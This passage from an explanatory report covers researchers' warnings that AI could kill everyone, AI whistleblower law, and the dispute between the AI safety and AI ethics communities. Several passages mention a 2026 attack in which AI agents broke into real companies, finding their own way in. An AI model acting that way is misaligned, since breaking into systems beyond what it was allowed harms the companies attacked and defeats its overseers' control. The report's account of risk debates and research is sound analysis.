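Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Chivers reported that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, also backed the warning. Alexander Turner, who proved the theorem about power-seeking and later worked at Google DeepMind, agreed that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone.

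These replies are good evidence that Coxon had not invented his colleagues' fear, but they don't confirm everything he wrote. He had said "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. The word "could" also fits a wide range of estimates, including 5 per cent, the median answer in the AI Impacts surveys. News outlets soon misreported Hubinger's number. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported that he put the risk under 10 per cent, and The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) attributed the figure to Coxon.

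Anthropic did not attack Coxon. When CNN asked for comment, the company pointed to a follow-up post in which Hubinger said that present AI poses little danger of this kind. Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had just said in public that his work might not succeed. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had risked most of his family's wealth to keep the right to say such things. Anthropic had a commercial reason to react differently, because Hubinger's warning could complicate its coming share sale, as The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* pointed out.

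Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels had already left Google DeepMind when Coxon spoke, although the Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reported that they quit days afterwards. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) notes that, according to his LinkedIn profile, Chughtai left in July, and Engels wrote that he had moved three weeks earlier to METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Coxon's posts can't have caused their resignations, but they may well have prompted the two men to explain themselves in public. That would fit Granovetter's account of how people decide to sign.

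### What the law protects

| | California | European Union | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to the AI Act from August 2026 | Before Congress since May 2025 |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Current and former workers, including contractors | Current and former employees, and contractors |
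| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI safety law | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or failure to respond to a specific danger |
| To whom | State or federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act | The company or the authorities, and the public in some emergencies | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |

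California's law also makes large developers provide an anonymous channel for reports. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed the group of people the law protects. Mills's headline calls Coxon, a former employee, a whistleblower, but he would probably have fallen outside that group because he trained models rather than assessing their risks. He also reported no specific danger or violation, and he went to the public instead of an official. For the same reasons, neither the European rules nor the American bill would clearly have covered his posts.

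That may be a reasonable place for the law to stop. An employee who reports a hidden accident gives the authorities something they can check, while anyone can predict extinction. The Right to Warn signatories argued for going further, on the grounds that a danger can be real before any law forbids it. The federal bill partly reflects this argument, since it covers a company's failure to respond to a specific danger.

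Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the bill, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It was still pending in November. If it doesn't pass before a new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and he would have to reintroduce it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a wider federal package would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules for the largest models. Whether California's protection for employees would survive depends on the final wording.

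The 2026 congressional elections may help employees speak out sooner than a new law would. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers, and that incoming committee chairs then promised to investigate AI companies. A committee can order employees to testify by subpoena, and a confidentiality agreement is a weak ground for refusing.

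### What caused the changes

AI builders who worried about safety started the move away from openness. Sutskever argued for it in 2016, and OpenAI acted on his argument in 2019 by withholding the full GPT-2 model, more than a year before it sold access to a language model. A commercial motive is unlikely, even though OpenAI set up a profit-making company a month after announcing GPT-2, because a business protecting a product would hardly have released the full model by November.

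By 2023 competition had become the main reason companies kept their methods secret, as Sutskever said. Companies worried only about safety could have shown their methods to trusted outsiders while keeping them from the public. Few did much of this until the incidents of 2026 made it hard to refuse outside evaluators. Safety had given companies a respectable reason for secrecy that was also profitable. The law has mostly pushed them toward disclosure. California, for example, now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

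Hinton, Bengio and Russell had even less to do with the end of OpenAI's exit agreements. Kokotajlo's refusal and Piper's reporting forced the company to retreat in May 2024, before the three endorsed the Right to Warn letter in June. Their influence on the law is easier to trace. They helped put whistleblower protection before the California legislature by supporting an earlier safety bill that included it. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024, and its sponsor introduced the narrower bill that became law the next year. The exit agreements probably influenced the federal bill more than the three researchers did. Grassley had questioned OpenAI about the agreements in 2024.

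Coxon was neither famous nor senior, yet his post had over 115 million views in about a day. Kokotajlo had said similar things in 2024 to a far smaller audience. The most obvious difference is that AI agents had broken into real companies between the two warnings. MPR News covered Coxon's resignation in that context in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Hubinger's reply also helped, because a current employee was confirming what a departing one had said.

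*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill a week after the resignation. Altman told Fortune that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) leaves open whether Coxon caused this delay or OpenAI had planned it anyway. Anthropic's share sale went ahead in November and broke records, so investors had not been scared off. Coxon probably affected the timing of some announcements more than anyone's plans.

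### Whether to resign or stay

Coxon first decided to leave because he didn't want to be part of the work any more, and only later thought that resigning might be useful. The two reasons need separate arguments, because anyone who resigns to reduce the danger has to consider what will happen afterwards, whereas a person can refuse to take part in a project they believe is wrong even if it carries on unchanged.

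In his reply to Coxon, Marks made the case for staying. He does safety research at Anthropic, where he can study the newest models, because he hopes it will make the worst outcomes less likely. Employees also have power as a group. OpenAI's staff used it in 2023 to get Altman reinstated, though they used it against the board that was supposed to restrain the company.

The economist Albert Hirschman described the trade-off in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave or complain, and those who care most are often the first to leave, which takes away the people most likely to complain. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a dangerous launch. Ten of them resign, and the company replaces them with ten people of whom only one would object:

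objectors left = 20 − 10 + 1 = 11

The company has lost almost half its internal opposition but hardly any of its ability to build AI. This assumes that people who stay will object when it matters. They may instead get used to the work, or tell themselves each year that next year will matter more. Bengio, who says he deceived himself in this way at a university, now urges safety-minded researchers to leave the leading companies.

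Whether to resign also depends on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his departure slowed Anthropic a little. If Marks left, Anthropic would lose some of its research on keeping models under control. Colleagues could partly replace either of them, but fewer people can do Marks's work. The argument for resigning is therefore stronger for people who work on capabilities, though those who joined recently and have unvested equity would lose more money by leaving.

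Researchers can have influence without working for an AI company. After leaving, Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read it. Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI to join METR, where he plans to study how misalignment arises in training and whether companies' safeguards are good enough. At METR he can examine the companies' models without working for them, but only as much as they choose to show METR.

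## The dispute with researchers who study present harms

The signatories of the March 2023 pause letter cited a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI is dangerous. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter on 31 March in a reply published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognise it, but called the rest "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds. They wanted attention on what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power among a few people.

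The four belong to AI ethics, the research community that studies harms such as discrimination and exploitation. Hinton and Bengio's concerns fall under AI safety, which focuses on severe accidents, misuse and loss of control.

### The researchers Google dismissed

Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where McMillan-Major was her doctoral student. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified as many as 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

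"Stochastic Parrots" argued that a language model strings words together by likelihood, without reference to meaning. It warned that large models use a lot of energy, that their training data is too vast for anyone to check for bigotry, and that their fluent text misleads readers. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and that December Google ended her employment, which it called a resignation and she called a firing. The journalist Julia Angwin notes that Gebru had also complained of discrimination at work. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

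When Hinton left Google in 2023, his warning made news worldwide. Meredith Whittaker, who had organised protests at Google and now runs the messaging service Signal, said Hinton hadn't supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took real risks much earlier in their careers. Hinton told CNN that their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. He later told Rolling Stone that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. He added that both were happening now and needed urgent attention, which critics often leave out when they quote him.

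The resentment is understandable. If people trust a warning more when it harms the speaker, they should have trusted Gebru and Mitchell at least as much as Hinton, who left Google on good terms. But the harm a speaker suffers doesn't show which danger is greater.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract?

Legislators have limited time and funders have limited money, so concern about one danger can draw both away from another. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the pause letter, said that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes this as a sign that harm to particular groups never counts as catastrophic.

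In June 2023 the journal Nature told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. His title refers to the worst-case argument that the more disastrous a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

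In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) go step by step through the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, this talk increases hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms. They doubt the first step, because the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also doubt that companies raise extinction to divert attention. OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, restricted criticism of every kind, not only criticism about present harms. But they accept that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

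Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines, mentioned earlier, are the most direct test. Participants recruited online saw five headlines on one theme, such as catastrophe, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. The figures below show how ratings changed after people read about catastrophe, compared with the control group.

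| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| AI can cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

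An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed that standard and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms too, so fear of one danger may spread to others.

This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make people forget about discrimination or misinformation. But participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a government can't spend the same million pounds on both problems. Repeated coverage over years might also have effects that five headlines don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators'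 attention.

### Papers and policies

Silva's study offers some evidence about institutions. She and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of each year's papers. Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, while their share stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent. Safety papers overtook them in 2025.

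Safety research therefore didn't displace ethics research overall, though ethics research might have grown faster without it. Most of the growth in safety research also wasn't obviously related to catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deceptive behaviour, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Far more were about the inner workings of networks, ways to break chatbots' safeguards, or training models to behave better. Fear of catastrophe may still motivate such work, and safety researchers also publish a lot outside conferences.

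Companies' safety policies support the critics better. Silva notes that the usual triggers for action are weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. Most policies have no trigger for discrimination, though she names Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. A company could follow its policy while its model treated Black job applicants unfairly. Anti-discrimination law may cover that case, but it doesn't require the company to look for the problem before release.

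Legislators have not simply adopted the priorities of those who warn of extinction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though the committee also said that catastrophe could not be ruled out. Nobody has shown how much money or legislative time would have gone to present harms if Hinton and Bengio had kept quiet.

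### Hype and responsibility

The researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots" accused the signatories of advertising AI, because warning that a machine might take over the world makes it sound very capable. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell says the letter promoted priorities that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that companies such as OpenAI revived the term AGI and made it central to their marketing.

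A claim can be true even if companies profit from it. The criticism was more persuasive in 2023, when the danger was mostly a forecast, than after AI agents had broken into real companies. A system that lacks understanding may be unreliable, but it can still do harm. Bender could say that those agents attached no meaning to the words they exchanged, and the break-ins would be just as serious.

The four also wrote that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Talk of a machine with its own aims can make an executive's decision look like something no one chose, and it can hide the people who do the work. In early 2023 TIME reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could filter it. Gebru told TIME that people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and that this helps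 to hide what is going on.

She is right that such language can mislead, but builders can be responsible for things they can't control. In many countries, the keeper of a tiger is liable for injuries the tiger causes, even if the keeper locked the cage carefully. If AI agents are as hard to control as Hinton thinks, that is a reason to hold companies to a stricter standard. In the Hugging Face attack, people had chosen how to test the agents, even though the agents found their own way in.

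### A narrow and well-funded circle

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attacked the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI. Torres once belonged to the movement the paper criticises. The two coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including effective altruism, transhumanism (which favours using technology to improve human beings) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future). They trace these ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which ranked people by supposed intelligence and tried to control who had children. They argue that the movement's prejudices survive among people trying to build AGI, and that talk of safety helps those people avoid accountability.

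Some of the connections are real. Nick Bostrom co-founded a transhumanist association, and in 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996 to a mailing list of Extropians, another of the seven groups. But the origin of an idea doesn't show whether it is true. Before any of these groups existed in their present form, Wiener described the danger of machines that pursue the wrong goal, and Hinton says he came to his view through research on hardware. The acronym also groups people who want to build AGI quickly with people who want to ban it.

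Gebru and Torres end by recommending systems built for defined tasks instead of one supposed to do everything, because engineers can test a system properly only if they know what it is for. Someone who rejects their whole history of TESCREAL could accept this argument, and many people who want to prohibit superintelligence would probably agree with it.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied how the AI safety community works by examining its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, get career advice from the same network and end up at an AI company. In 2022 the network received a large sum from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which went bankrupt that year.

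People who meet, fund and cite one another may stop noticing which of their assumptions an outsider would question. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites this risk of monoculture and proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. Safety researchers had good reason to form a separate network, though, because universities took little interest in the subject for years, and Legg's first safety recruit feared for his career. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says AI safety has broadened in response to criticism and now includes, for example, the engineering of whole systems and technical work on governance. AI ethics also has its own conferences and shared assumptions, but hardly anyone has studied its culture in the same way.

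### How separate the communities are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences and used keywords to classify the authors as safety or ethics researchers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined people on the same side. Their figures imply that 47 per cent of collaborations were within safety and 36 per cent within ethics. The other 17 per cent joined people on different sides, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if people had chosen co-authors regardless of side.

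The gap is wide, but the method probably exaggerates it. More than half of these authors had keywords from both fields in their work, and the published percentages are consistent only if Roytburg and Miller left those authors out or assigned each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because 58 per cent of the shortest connecting chains of co-authors pass through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network rather than the dispute.

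Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score how 3,555 papers, about half on AI ethics and half on AI safety, engaged with the other field. They checked some of the scores themselves. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged, meaning that the paper neither discussed the other field in any depth nor combined the two. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

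Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their count can't show that, since someone writing about bias in mortgage lending has no particular reason to mention a machine takeover. Only 32 papers attacked the other side's whole approach (1.5 per cent of the ethics papers and 0.3 per cent of the safety papers). The two sides mostly ignore each other in print, but the study did not cover social media, where much of the hostility appears.

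### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

Field describes the online debate as increasingly tribal, citing labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". A doomer is someone who expects AI to end in disaster, though people also use the word to portray their opponents that way. An accelerationist wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Some people adopted that label themselves after the online movement effective accelerationism began in 2022.

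The labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" each combine an estimate of the danger with a policy and a personality. People call Hinton a doomer although he thinks humanity will probably survive, and they use the same word for someone who puts the risk at 99 per cent. In Field's survey, only 17 per cent of respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, while far more thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Many sceptics therefore do not object to safety research, so calling them accelerationists is inaccurate.

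People in the ethics and safety communities also insult each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention safety researchers who dismiss ethicists as "AI capability deniers", and critics who accuse the founders of AI safety of malign intent. Researchers who expect such labels have a reason to keep quiet, which makes it harder for colleagues to learn what they think. Labels can also associate peaceful people with violent ones. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says a 2026 attack was motivated by the same "doomer" canon that inspired Altman to found OpenAI. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, condemned the attack unequivocally.

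### Common ground after 2026

One way to end the dispute is to redefine the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety as all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Gebru's study of face analysis would then count as safety research. The definition is sensible, but it wouldn't redirect any funding by itself, and ethicists might reasonably fear being absorbed into a larger field.

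*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) links present harms directly to catastrophic ones, arguing that the damage AI already does to politics and society could make other disasters worse. For instance, if synthetic media destroyed trust in public information, a government would find it harder to manage a pandemic. On this view, someone worried only about extinction still has a reason to work on misinformation, though perhaps not on unfair lending.

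Joint research on particular problems looks more promising. Developers use filters to train models to avoid toxic language, but several studies have found that these filters treat African American English as more offensive than other English. A team from both fields could measure what a safeguard prevents and whom it harms. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that a model passes only if it resists attempts to break its safeguards and treats groups fairly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying how large numbers of AI systems behave together. They found only six papers on this subject that connected the two fields, in a collection that ended a year before the Hugging Face attack.

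The attack made loss of control a present harm, with a victim and a company that had to answer for it. Since then the two sides' demands have moved closer together. In 2023 the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" wanted regulation that would force companies to disclose how they build their systems and hold them accountable for the results. In the autumn of 2026 Hinton and Bengio asked for auditors inside companies and a record of every failure.

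Their priorities have changed less. In November 2026, four months after the attack, Silva repeated the charge that AI safety descends from eugenics. The autumn proposals dealt with hacking and runaway progress, but not with low-paid data workers or artists whose work companies had taken. The proposals also relied on scientists, companies and governments to set the rules. The four authors had asked that people already affected by AI have a say, such as migrants facing automated border checks and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output.
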